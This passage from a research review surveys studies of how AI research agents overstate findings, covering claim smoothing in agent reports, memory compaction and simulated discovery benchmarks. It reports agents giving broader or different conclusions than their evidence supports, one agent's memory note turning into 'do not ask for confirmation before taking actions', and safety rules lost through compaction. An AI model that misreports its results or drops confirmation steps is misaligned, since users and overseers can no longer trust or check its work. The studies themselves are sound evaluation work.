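All ten of those models date from 2025 or earlier. In their 2026 follow-up, Peters and colleagues asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Each conclusion was worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge. Psychologists rated the generics 0.3 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.5 points lower. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.3 points higher than laypeople did, and DeepSeek rated them 0.5 points higher.

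The researchers then asked for the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of people chose the bare generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment", and 64% chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. So ChatGPT-5's broad wording may partly be a style chosen for an imagined reader, which better analysis wouldn't change.

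Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). Across four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more was 23–32% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 25–27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5, 46–60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. In one recurring pattern, "scope expansion", a system reports a result from a particular set-up without stating the conditions.

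Claude models were the most faithful in 2025, but OpenAI's did better here, so a ranking of companies from one study may not hold for another task or generation of models. The percentages are also uncertain, because a person who scored 73 of the conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

Singha Roy and colleagues also looked for a cause. Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Otherwise they relied on search results, which seldom include a paper's limitations. (An abstract can have a similar effect: in a test of one model, *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that the main result usually seemed stronger from the abstract than from the discussion.) The researchers then gave the agents the full documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both:

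| What the agent received | Luna, scores of 3 or more | Sonnet 5, scores of 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

The instructions worked best when the agent could see all the evidence. After a day of experiments, an agent may no longer be able to see all of it.

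### What a compressed log leaves out

A language model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for hours has to shorten its records. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes Albert, an experimental system built at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In Albert, a team of agents explores a simulated world for up to 24 hours and tries to discover its laws. An Explorer makes the first observations. Then a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director picks an experiment, a Technician carries it out, and the cycle repeats. Every action and reading goes into a raw log. When the log approaches the model's limit, a Chronicler compresses the older part into a knowledge base. From then on, the Theorist works from the knowledge base and the recent part of the log.

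Imagine that the powder experiment had gone through such a system. The raw log might contain:

- 40 °C: 8.1
- 50 °C: 9.9
- 60 °C: 10.2, 11.9, 13.1

A Chronicler could fairly compress this to "the reading rises by about 0.18 per degree". But a Theorist who sees only that sentence cannot tell that the agent tested two of the three temperatures only once and never went above 60 °C, or that the whole rise, from 8.1 to a mean of 11.7, is no larger than that mean's uncertainty of ±3.6. A slightly longer entry would preserve all this: "60 °C: mean 11.7, s = 1.46, n = 3; single runs at 40 and 50 °C; nothing above 60 °C." A later agent can recalculate the interval from the mean, s and n.

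Rowstron and Chadha list "loss of information during summarisation" among the ways Albert can fail, but they did not measure what the Chronicler drops. Albert's scores also don't measure how often it overclaims, because they count the correct laws in the best of three attempts and deduct nothing for false ones. An agent that reports three correct laws and two false ones scores the same as one that reports only the three correct ones. On this measure, Albert running on GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, but no more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics.

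Studies of other long-running agents have measured some of these losses. Many of these agents use compaction, in which a model writes a summary that replaces the history. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that told it to keep safety rules. 53% of the rules survived one round of compaction, and 10% survived five. Sample sizes and error bars might survive more or less often than safety rules, but few prompts ask a model to keep them.

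Compaction also mixes observations with guesses. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) explains that the agent then can't tell which summary entries came from its environment and which the summarising model inferred. In 29 of the 35 failed attempts the paper analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. This doesn't show how often summaries mislead agents, because the analysis covered only failures. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), an agent cannot detect such errors from the compacted text alone and would need the original log.

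Repeated rewriting can damage lessons that started out sound. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents drew lessons from a fixed pool of useful experiences, such as problems they had already solved. The lessons became less useful as the agents kept revising them, partly because the agents grouped experiences with no common structure before generalising from them. An agent running experiments would make the same mistake if it fitted one rule to runs from two regimes.

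*The Memory Trap* (2026), which tested Claude models up to Opus 4.8, distinguishes overgeneralising when writing a note from overgeneralising when reading it. In an example of the first, a user tells the agent to go ahead without checking, and the agent's note becomes "do not ask for confirmation before taking actions". Careful notes solve only part of the problem, because an agent may still infer a broader rule during a later task from a note that kept its original scope.

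### An audit of 252 recorded relations

A store of findings can also mislead if it lists strong laws and loose correlations in the same way. Mao and Zou (2026), in *Minimum Description Length Unsupervisedly Separates Law-Grade from Statistical-Grade Knowledge*, found this problem in their discovery program. The program searches public archives of planetary positions, spectra, crystals and climate records for formulas that link one variable to another. They call it an agent in the older sense of a system that perceives and acts, and no language model proposes, accepts or grades its formulas.

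The program had recorded 252 relations. It accepted each one because it predicted held-out data, typically with an R² of at least 0.5, where R² is the share of the variation that a formula accounts for. The project's charter described the value of all this knowledge as compression, meaning that each formula gives a shorter description of the data. Mao and Zou found no compression for 216 of the relations (86%), which they class as statistical regularities instead of laws.

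To see how the measure works, imagine sending someone n readings, rounded to steps of size δ. Without a formula, this takes about

L₀ = (n/2) · log₂(2πe · σ² / δ²) bits,

where σ² is the variance of the readings. With a formula, the receiver can predict each reading, so you only need to send the formula and its errors. If the errors have variance σₑ², this takes

L₁ = (bits for the formula) + (n/2) · log₂(2πe · σₑ² / δ²) bits.

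The compression ratio is L₀ / L₁, and a ratio of 1 means the formula saves nothing. Mao and Zou set δ to a millionth of the readings' standard deviation, so each reading takes about 22 bits to encode without a formula. A formula with an R² of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance unexplained, which saves ½ · log₂ 10, or about 1.7 bits per reading. Stating the formula uses up part of that saving.

| R² | Bits saved per reading, before the cost of the formula | Compression ratio |
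|---|---|---|
| 0.541 | 0.6 | 1.004 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 1.15 |
| 1 − 10⁻¹² | 19.9 | 8.7 |

Only a nearly exact formula gets a high ratio. Eight relations scored above 1.5, and all eight were known laws or identities, including the formula for hydrogen's spectral lines and the law that links a planet's speed to its distance from the Sun.

The measure depends heavily on how precise the data are. The same planetary law scored 4.62 for Mercury and 1.22 for Uranus. By the same arithmetic, a true law would score only about 1.4 if the noise in the readings were 1% of their spread. Mao and Zou acknowledge that a law tested on noisy measurements would count as statistical. The 86% figure also includes a lot of repetition, because 170 of the 252 entries use one template for a damped oscillation, and at least 134 of those must be among the 216 that don't compress. A high ratio also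 doesn't show how widely a formula applies, since a formula can fit exactly in one regime and fail in the next.

An agent with a few noisy readings therefore couldn't use this ratio to recognise a law. Mao and Zou's change to the record-keeping is easier to adopt. Every new entry must now include its compression ratio, with its R² kept in a linked record, so readers don't have to guess a relation's strength from its presence on the list. A knowledge base like Albert's could similarly require each entry to state the number of replicates and the range tested.

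### A famous law in place of the measured one

A language model can fill the gaps in thin data with a law it learned in training, but that law has a much wider scope than the agent's own runs could support. Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, tested whether an agent gives up a famous law when it is wrong. The test uses pairs of simulated worlds, one following the familiar law and the other a slightly altered version. Examples of altered laws are gravity that weakens with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and drag that grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with Python tools, received a table of observations with neutral variable names and had to report a law.

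Chauhan checked each reported law in two ways: whether it predicted new data, and whether it had the correct form.

| Altered law | Predicted new data | Had the correct form |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Drag | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Spring | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Pendulum | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Two other families | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| All | 8 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The agent could abandon even Newton's law of gravity. In one trial, it noticed that the orbit's closest point kept shifting, which an inverse-square law doesn't allow, and estimated the exponent at 2.30. (Claude Opus 4.6 likewise rejected the false belief planted in the detector study.) The gravity laws mostly failed the prediction test, perhaps because small errors in other constants build up over several orbits.

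One of the drag trials comes closest here to direct evidence that an agent can analyse its data soundly and still report the wrong law in the write-up. The agent let the exponent vary and got about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it reported linear drag because that was simpler. The reported law still passed the prediction test on new data, so that test alone would not have revealed the error.

These results don't show that the laws' fame misled the agent. Chauhan had graded only 22 of 60 planned trials. Just two of those used unaltered laws, and the agent got both right, so there is almost nothing to compare the failures with. Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the observations were good enough to tell each altered law from the familiar one. If they weren't, an agent with no memory of physics might have missed the altered laws too. Two of the 15 misses were answers that the grading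 software couldn't read.

Choosing the simpler drag law was defensible because it predicted the motion well. The agent could have reported that linear drag fits these trajectories adequately and that a free fit gives an exponent of about 1.54.

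## Whether agents repeat measurements before they generalise

Even an agent that words its conclusions carefully will claim too much if it stopped measuring too soon or ignored noise when fitting a law to its data. Most of the evidence on both faults comes from simulated systems with hidden rules, because researchers know the right answer in these systems and can see every experiment the agent chose.

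### Stopping at the first rule that fits

Werbrouck, Lindsay and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing*, had agents play a parlour game in which aliens run a market that sells almost anything, and the agent has to work out what they won't sell. The agent can ask about one item at a time and learns only whether it is for sale. The hidden rule is that the aliens sell nothing whose name contains an m or a p. An agent earned a point for naming each of these letters and lost half a point for naming an extra one.

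When the agents could choose how many questions to ask, GPT-5 clearly did best and asked far more questions than the others. GPT-5 mini and three Gemini models (2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash) mostly made a few observations, stated a rule that matched them, and stopped.

Agents very often began with "apple", which the aliens refuse. Some then guessed that the aliens reject words with a double p, tested the guess, and confirmed it. An agent could easily do this by trying "pepper" and "slipper", which the aliens refuse, and "bread" and "orange", which they sell. Asking for a pear would have exposed the mistake. The aliens do refuse every word with a double p, since every such word contains a p. But the rule also suggests that they would sell everything else, including pears and lemons, which is wrong.

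Werbrouck and colleagues then told the agents to ask an exact number of questions, from 5 to 90, and the scores improved markedly. They conclude that the weaker models had stopped too soon. But the larger number of questions may not explain all of the improvement, because the new instructions also told agents to keep refining their hypothesis and to admit when they didn't know the answer.

An agent needs more runs to detect a rarer effect. The aliens refuse words with an m or a p, which make up about 32% of the 10,000 common English words the researchers checked, so eight random words would include at least one refusal about 95% of the time. If the aliens refused only words with a z, which make up 1.3% of the list, an agent would need about 230 random words for the same chance, and ten sales in a row would be very weak evidence that no rule exists.

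The game has two limits as evidence. Language models process text in chunks instead of letters, so they often misjudge spelling. GPT-5 mini found the ban on p and sensibly remarked that there must be another rule, because several refused words had no p in them, but its list of such words included "potato", "pear" and "grape". The aliens' answers also carry no noise, so asking about the same word twice would be pointless. The game tests whether agents try enough different things, not whether they replicate. (In the same team's simulated chemical reactor, agents also used much less than their allotted time until software prompted them to continue.)

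*DiscoverPhysics*, by Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), tests newer models on noisy data from 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as a force that keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. The agent can run up to 16 rounds of experiments. In each round it places test particles, chooses how they start and when to observe them, and receives their paths with 5% random noise added. It can also ask for a least-squares fit of a law it has proposed.

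At the end, the agent submits its law as code and a written explanation. Wiemann and colleagues test the code on how well it predicts the paths of new particles. Claude Opus 4.6 scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against criteria that people wrote for each world. An attempt passes if the prediction error is below 10% and the explanation scores at least 0.9.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 22%. Given five attempts at each world, they passed 50% and 36%, and none of the other nine models passed more than about 9%. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, with a typical error of 0.002 compared with 0.01 for Opus, but their explanations were about equally good.

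Wiemann and colleagues also repeated the test with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 rounds. Opus 4.7 improved on both scores with every increase in the budget. GPT-5.5's predictions kept improving, but its explanations and pass rate did not improve significantly beyond four rounds. The researchers think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then refine its constants. If so, the extra data made the constants more precise but did not make the law more correct.

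Some of the newest models may have a similar habit. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work. It reports that on the research tasks, the models relied on first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings. This evidence is indirect, because a first attempt at a research task is not the same as a single measurement.

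### More runs in the wrong place

Two attempts by Opus 4.7 at the same world show why counting runs isn't enough. The force in this world reverses direction at regular intervals. In one attempt, the agent noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, asked for observations over much longer times, and submitted the correct law after four rounds. In the other, it looked at the early motion and guessed a force that weakens with distance but stays constant over time. It then observed the particles over shorter and shorter times. The force hardly changes in such short times, so each new round fit the guess, and the agent submitted the wrong law after five rounds. Repeating each short measurement ten times would only have made the wrong law look more certain.

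Wiemann and colleagues looked for the main cause of each failure to predict accurately in their 11 public worlds. Each model made 55 attempts at these worlds.

| Main cause of failure | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Chose experiments that could not separate rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Mishandled close encounters between particles in the code | 2 | 8 |
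| Wrote code that did not match its own reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too early | 3 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 20 |

Stopping too early was the main cause in only 3 of the 50 failures. In one of these, Opus 4.7 submitted its law after 2 of the 16 rounds. In another, it stopped at round 5 even though the constant it had fitted was 2.6 times smaller than the value it had derived from theory. Adding the nine failures from poorly chosen experiments brings the total to 12, or about a quarter. Elsewhere in the paper, Wiemann and colleagues name insufficient experimentation as the primary cause of failure, which this count supports only weakly. The count is rough, however, because Opus 4.7 sorted the failures, including its own, and had to choose one cause for each attempt even when several applied.

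### Repeating the same run

In four failures, Opus 4.7 dismissed a real effect as noise, which is the opposite of the usual worry. In a world with hidden matter, the agent measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain. It attributed this to noise and to the chaotic motion of particles that pass close to each other, and never proposed that anything was hidden. Repeating the measurement would have been an easy test, because only a real excess would persist across repeats. Allowing too much for noise can also leave an agent with a law that is too broad, as it did here when the agent kept assuming that the visible particles account for everything.

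Opus 4.7 did use replicates in at least one case. When Wiemann and colleagues raised the noise to 50% in a world with 26 particles, the agent compared two identical experiments, inferred from the very different positions that the noise was large, and planned to "use repeated runs to average". Its explanations in that world remained good at this noise level. In a world with two particles, where each experiment produces much less data, both models' explanations became much worse once the noise exceeded 20%.

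This is direct evidence that an agent can repeat a run and reason correctly from the difference between the results. But it is only one response, produced with ten times the noise of the main test, and Wiemann and colleagues did not count how often agents repeated an experiment.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) publishes two records of GPT-5.5 at work. Its benchmark, SciLaws, has 118 problems from published research. In one version of each problem, the agent queries a simulator that follows a hidden law, which is an altered form of a published one. The simulator adds noise modelled on real data, and the agent can take up to three readings at each point.

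In one record, on the rise of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, GPT-5.5 began by requesting three readings at each of 20 dates, and later averaged the repeats before fitting curves. In the other, on how strongly different crystals bend light, it began with one reading at each of 18 points. It recovered the complete hidden law for the crystals but only the general trend for carbon dioxide. Averaging the repeats reduced the noise in the carbon dioxide data, but the agent still submitted a quadratic curve after fitting an exponential one, which was the right kind.

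We can't conclude from two different problems that repeating measurements makes no difference. It's unclear whether GPT-5.5 chose to repeat measurements in the carbon dioxide task, because the sample request in its instructions was also for three readings.

### What happens to the laws when noise increases

In *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models*, Nägele and Marquardt (2025) tested how well an agent finds laws at different noise levels. Their agent, SciExplorer, runs on GPT-5. It can take up to 100 steps to investigate a simulated system and writes its own code to analyse the results. They tested it on four systems: a moving particle, a wave-like field, and two arrangements of quantum spins. The agent made six attempts at each of two noise levels for every system.

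The agent always found a highly accurate model in at least one of its six attempts, but its results became less consistent as the noise increased. The best of six is a generous measure, because someone who runs the agent once will not know whether they got the good attempt. Nägele and Marquardt suggest running several investigations and keeping the model that best predicts new measurements, which a laboratory can do without knowing the true law. They also asked the agent to choose the best of its five attempts at each mechanical system. It reliably chose the correct model if any attempt had found it. Otherwise, it often chose a model with the right general behaviour over the most accurate one.

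In the quantum systems, the researchers controlled the noise through the number of measurements behind each reading. A single measurement of a spin gives only +1 or −1, and the quantity of interest is the average, m. With N measurements, the standard error of that average is

√((1 − m²) / N),

which is never more than 1/√N. A reading based on 100 measurements can have a standard error of up to 0.1, and one based on 10,000 up to 0.01. N therefore works like a number of replicates, except that the researchers set it and the agent could not spend part of its budget on raising it.

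This is the closest any of these experiments comes to varying the number of replicates, but Nägele and Marquardt scored how accurate the agent's model was, not how broadly the agent stated it. The alien market experiment varied the number of runs, but without noise. None of these studies tests whether agents make narrower claims when they have fewer replicates.

SciExplorer's failures happened mostly because it committed to a model before its analysis had gone far enough. In the quantum systems, it sometimes measured so few quantities that a wrong model fitted all its readings.

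### Good fits to limited data

The other version of each SciLaws problem shows the same difficulty with real data. The agent cannot run experiments. It receives a fixed set of measurements or other scientific records and must find a formula that predicts held-out ones.

In one of these tasks, GPT-5.4 mini received 37 data points about how electric charge is spread inside the proton. The data covered electron collisions up to a strength of 1.83 (in the usual units), and the formula had to predict results up to 5.85. The agent tried six types of formula. All six fitted the data about equally well, with a typical error of 0.012, but their predictions at 5.85 ranged from 0.09 to 1.02. The agent had printed these predictions, so it could see that the data did not settle which one was right. It then submitted a formula that predicts 0.34. The benchmark accepts only a formula, so the agent was not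 hiding its uncertainty. A laboratory report that gave the same formula without a range would greatly overstate what the data support.

A formula can also include a feature that does not appear in the data. In another task, the agents received measurements of how readily gold nuclei capture neutrons of different energies. At certain energies, called resonances, a nucleus captures neutrons far more readily, which produces a sharp peak. Qwen3.7-Max's formula fit better than those of the other 13 models and better than the best published formula. But it included a second resonance near 47 electronvolts that was absent from the data, and a physicist would read that term as a claim about gold nuclei.

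Huang and colleagues scored scientific validity separately from fit, using requirements taken from the source papers. The formula for gold met two of its five requirements. It also failed a check for formulas that contain too many adjustable numbers, which reduced its validity score to zero. The paper does not show the agent's working, so the extra peak may have come from fitting noise or from information about gold in the model's training data.

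The gold formula is an extreme case, but fit predicted validity poorly throughout the benchmark. Huang and colleagues compared every pair of models on each problem, counting ties in validity as half. The model with the better fit also had the higher validity score in 53.6% of cases, barely more than chance. The figure rose only to 66.4% when the gap in fit was large. GPT-6, the strongest model in the test, roughly matched the best published formulas on fit and met 83% of the requirements.

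### Whether stated ranges contain the true value

An agent with little data can still report its results honestly by giving a wide enough range. Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) measured how well agents do this in *SciResearch-Eval*, a benchmark from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The agent must find three thermal properties of a simulated plate: how easily heat flows through it, how much heat it stores, and how fast it loses heat to the air. It receives the results of one heating experiment and can design up to four more. It then fits a simulator to the temperatures and reports each property with a 95% range. If the agent is well calibrated, its ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time.

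Agents could reach that figure by giving enormous ranges, so Weston and colleagues also use a score that penalises width. On a logarithmic scale (base 10), for a range from l to u,

score = (u − l) + 40 × (the distance by which the range misses the true value).

Lower scores are better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025, a wide range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, and a narrow range that misses the true value, such as 1.15 to 1.25, scores 8.66.

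When the data were too weak to determine every property, the ranges given by the current Claude models and GPT-6 Astra almost always contained the true values, which is good evidence that recent agents can allow for noise. Most of these models did badly when the simulator lacked some of the real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate or a conductivity that changes with temperature. The table shows how often their ranges contained the true value in those cases.

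| Model | Default reasoning setting | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 21% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 20% | 17% |

Replicates would not have fixed this error, because they reduce only the noise. In one example with a glued joint, the simulator's best fit underestimated the conductivity by 12%, and repeating the experiment would only have narrowed the range around that wrong value. The misfit between the simulator and the measured temperatures pointed to the error, because it followed a pattern and was up to 25 times larger than the noise.

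GPT-6 Astra succeeded mainly by choosing experiments in which the flawed simulator was nearly right. In one task, the plate's conductivity rose with temperature, and the agent had to report its value at room temperature, which was 0.70. Opus 5.5 heated the plate strongly every time and reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added experiments with gentle heating, which hardly changes the conductivity, and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72. Opus already had enough data for a good answer, since the conductivities from its two fits, at different amounts of heating, extrapolate to 0.71 for no heating.

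Astra based its final answer on a single experiment in 96% of the cases with missing physics, and Opus did so in 39%. Relying on one experiment was not the mistake, because each experiment contains enough temperature readings to estimate the thermometer noise, and Astra picked one that the simulator could explain. Opus more often made the mistake of combining experiments that the simulator could not explain.

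Weston and colleagues then tried to improve the three Claude 5.5 models with hints. Telling them to widen their ranges because the simulator might be biased had no effect. Describing Astra's strategy made their scores 1.6 to 2.5 times better, but their ranges contained the true value hardly more often. Their estimates moved closer to the truth, but the agents also narrowed their ranges.

More reasoning helped much more. Opus 5.5 scored 23 times better at its highest reasoning setting than at its default. At the setting just below the highest, it reached a similar score and its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time, but it needed about 47,000 output tokens per task instead of 3,500. Long reasoning was not enough, since Qwen3.8 wrote about 70,000 tokens per task by default and still missed most of the true values.

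These results cover only one kind of simulated measurement, and every agent could run at most four extra experiments. The instructions also required a range for each property, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents would include ranges unprompted in a free-form report.

Each agent also had to predict the temperatures in a much stronger heating experiment that it could not run. These predictions did not reveal the errors of the current Claude models and Astra either. In every case with missing physics, their predicted temperature ranges contained the result, even when their ranges for the plate's properties were wrong.

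## Signals whose source has not been identified

In the heated-plate test, every agent had the information that its sensor measured temperature. Laboratory agents often have less information than this. Many readings are non-specific signals, meaning that several causes can produce them. A reading is an unidentified signal if nobody has established its physical source. An agent may name the wrong cause because it summarised its evidence badly, which better analysis can fix, or because the evidence could not support any specific cause, in which case only a different measurement can help.

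### Two substances and two sensors

Suppose a chamber contains amounts A and B of two substances, and a sensor responds to both:

sensor 1 = A + 0.6B

The reading moves from 10 to 13, and an agent that thinks of this as the "A sensor" reports that substance A rose by 30%. A second sensor, which responds mainly to B, moves from 2 to 7:

sensor 2 = 0.2A + B

Before the change, the only amounts that fit both readings are A = 10 and B = 0. After it, the equations are A + 0.6B = 13 and 0.2A + B = 7. Subtracting 0.6 times the second equation from the first gives 0.88A = 8.8, so the amount of substance A is still 10 and B is now 5.

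More replicates of sensor 1 would never reveal the mistake. The amounts (A = 13, B = 0), (A = 10, B = 5) and (A = 7, B = 10) all give a reading of 13. A thousand replicates would establish the mean as 13.00, but all three pairs would still fit, because B adds the same 3 units to every reading.

The second sensor helps only because it responds to the substances in a different proportion. If it measured 0.5A + 0.3B, its reading would always be half that of sensor 1 and would add no information about which substance had changed. With the original pair, if each sensor has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the calculated value of A has a standard deviation of about 1.3σ. Replicates become useful again because averaging them reduces this error.

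Even this solution assumes that the chamber contains only A and B. If sensor 2 also responded fully to a third substance, C, then A = 13, B = 0 and C = 4.4 would fit both readings, and the agent's original claim could be true.

An agent with only sensor 1 could not have found the right answer however it analysed the data, but it could have reported the 30% rise in the reading and said that it had not distinguished A from B.

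### A growth signal with the wrong name

Werbrouck and colleagues, who devised the alien market, also gave agents a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition (ALD), a process used in the semiconductor industry. In ALD, two gases react with a surface in turn. Each reaction stops once it has used up the available sites, so every cycle adds a thin layer of controlled thickness. The agents could choose the gases, temperatures and exposure times, but they had only a pressure sensor and a sensor for changes in mass. A rise in mass shows that material has stuck to the surface, but several reactions can cause such a rise.

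The agents discovered atomic layer deposition (ALD) in all three runs when half a second of exposure was enough to complete each reaction. The researchers then made one reaction slower and its chemical harder to evaporate. An expert would have heated that chemical from 300 to 550 kelvin and supplied it for at least 40 seconds. Instead, every agent settled on a process with very low growth and described it as resembling chemical vapour deposition, in which material builds up continuously. Doubling the experimental time from 3,600 to 7,200 seconds didn't help.

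Giving the agents a reference value did help. Werbrouck and colleagues stated in the prompt that a single layer usually weighs between 10 and 50 nanograms per square centimetre, so an agent could recognise that its growth was far too low. Of the three agents given this hint, one still got stuck and another identified the slow reaction and achieved full, controlled growth. The third heated the reactor until one of the chemicals decomposed, and called the resulting growth "ALD-like".

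The agent was right that the mass had increased, and only the name it used was wrong. The name implies that growth stops by itself, whereas a decomposing chemical keeps depositing material for as long as it flows. The agent could have checked this with the sensors it had, by lengthening the exposure and seeing whether the growth levelled off. The mass sensor was good enough, so the error came from the agent's choice of experiments and its wording. This is direct evidence of overgeneralisation by cause, though it comes from one run of a simulation in 2025. Three runs are also too few to show how often the reference value helps.

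### Faults in the equipment

Microscope operators routinely see signals that could have more than one cause. A streaky image may come from debris on the surface or from an unstable tip, and a pair of features may be two real structures or one structure that a double tip has imaged twice. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent cannot distinguish physical states that produce the same readings. Their experiments, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, include several hard cases.

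In one test, the operator deliberately bent a tip and didn't tell the agent. The agent first reported seeing the crystal's atomic lattice, but the operator rejected that claim. It later noticed spikes in the current over areas that looked completely smooth, and proposed that the tip had a second conducting point. It then tried every procedure it had for reshaping a tip and stopped, without ever suggesting that the tip was bent. An operator who took over couldn't obtain a full image of the lattice either, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the available readings may not have been enough to identify the bend. An ordinary photograph shows the bend, but the agent had no camera pointed at the tip.

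The jammed motor was different, because the agent could have measured the tip's movement from its own images. It eventually realised that the number of steps it had commanded did not show how far the tip had moved. Even after the operator told it about the jam and raised the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip by only about 6.5 nanometres. The researchers worked out this distance later by following the same defects from one image to the next.

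Another agent spent 222 minutes reshaping a tip and looking for a clean area, then recommended replacing or mechanically reshaping the tip. The operator instead rotated the sample by 120 degrees, which the software cannot do, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild reshaping. The tip had probably been nearly good enough already, and the main problem was the dirty surface.

Error messages can also leave the cause of a failure unclear. In August 2026, Anthropic announced early trials of its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents operate laboratory equipment. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used it to automate a protein measurement that involves a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader. Foam in the samples caused errors, and the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise these as physical failures instead of software bugs.

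This is a single anecdote without counts, but a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. In a more successful case, Claude adjusted a laser and used a camera to see where the beam had moved. The camera measured the command's effect separately from the command. A common standard makes such checks easier to set up, but as Cheng and colleagues note, it can provide only the measurements that the instrument makes.

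### The missed calibration offset

An agent can also mistake its own calibration error for a property of the sample. This may have happened in the third diamond project of Isogawa and colleagues, where the agent running on GPT-5.5 needed human advice to consider a calibration error.

To measure how long a spin keeps its phase, the agent sets the microwaves slightly away from the spin's resonant frequency. The signal then oscillates at a frequency equal to this offset. If the agent has misjudged the resonant frequency, the actual offset differs from the intended one, so the signal oscillates at an unexpected frequency. The agent could then mistake this oscillation for the carbon-13 signal it was looking for.

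The calibration went wrong because the agent applied a sensible warning in its memory file too broadly. The warning was not to treat a successful curve fit as proof that a resonance exists, but the agent also stopped using fits to locate the resonance. It relied instead on the lowest point it had sampled and chose 3.8759 gigahertz. Based on a later scan, it moved up to 3.8765 gigahertz. This shift of 0.6 megahertz is large compared with the planned offsets of 1 to 1.5 megahertz.

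Isogawa and colleagues turned this project into a test. They gave models the project's files as they stood at five points, including the newest data, and asked for an analysis and a next step. A model passed if it proposed that a calibration error could have affected the oscillation. The table shows the number of passes in 100 attempts at each reasoning setting.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Highest |
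|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 17 | 21 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 42 | 55 | 49 |

Most attempts missed the possibility, although the files contained enough information for some attempts to raise it. The number of misses doesn't measure how often models overclaimed, because a model that cautiously declined to draw any conclusion about carbon-13 also failed if it didn't mention the calibration.

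More reasoning can also lead to more false reports. In the same team's test with empty microwave scans, when the prompt didn't describe the apparatus, GPT-5.5 made more than three times as many false reports at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest. A model that considers more explanations is more likely to think of the right one, but it may also find explanations for noise.

### DNA that stuck to the beads

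In Google's laboratory work, a control showed that most of an apparent success was false. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) had agents on Google's Gemini models design aptamers, which are short strands of DNA that fold up and bind to a chosen protein. The targets were myoglobin, which has no natural groove for DNA, and thrombin, which has two. In each of three rounds, the agents designed roughly 1,000 strands and people did the lab work. From the second round on, the agents first analysed the previous round's results.

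The researchers mixed the strands with magnetic beads coated in the protein, washed away whatever didn't stick, and sequenced the rest. A strand is "enriched" if it makes up a larger share of the mixture afterwards than before. But an enriched strand may have stuck to the bead instead of the protein, so the researchers tested the same strands on bare beads and on beads coated with other proteins.

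| Round | Strands enriched at least twofold on myoglobin beads | New myoglobin designs that still counted as binders after correction for bare beads | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 10.2% | 75.0% |
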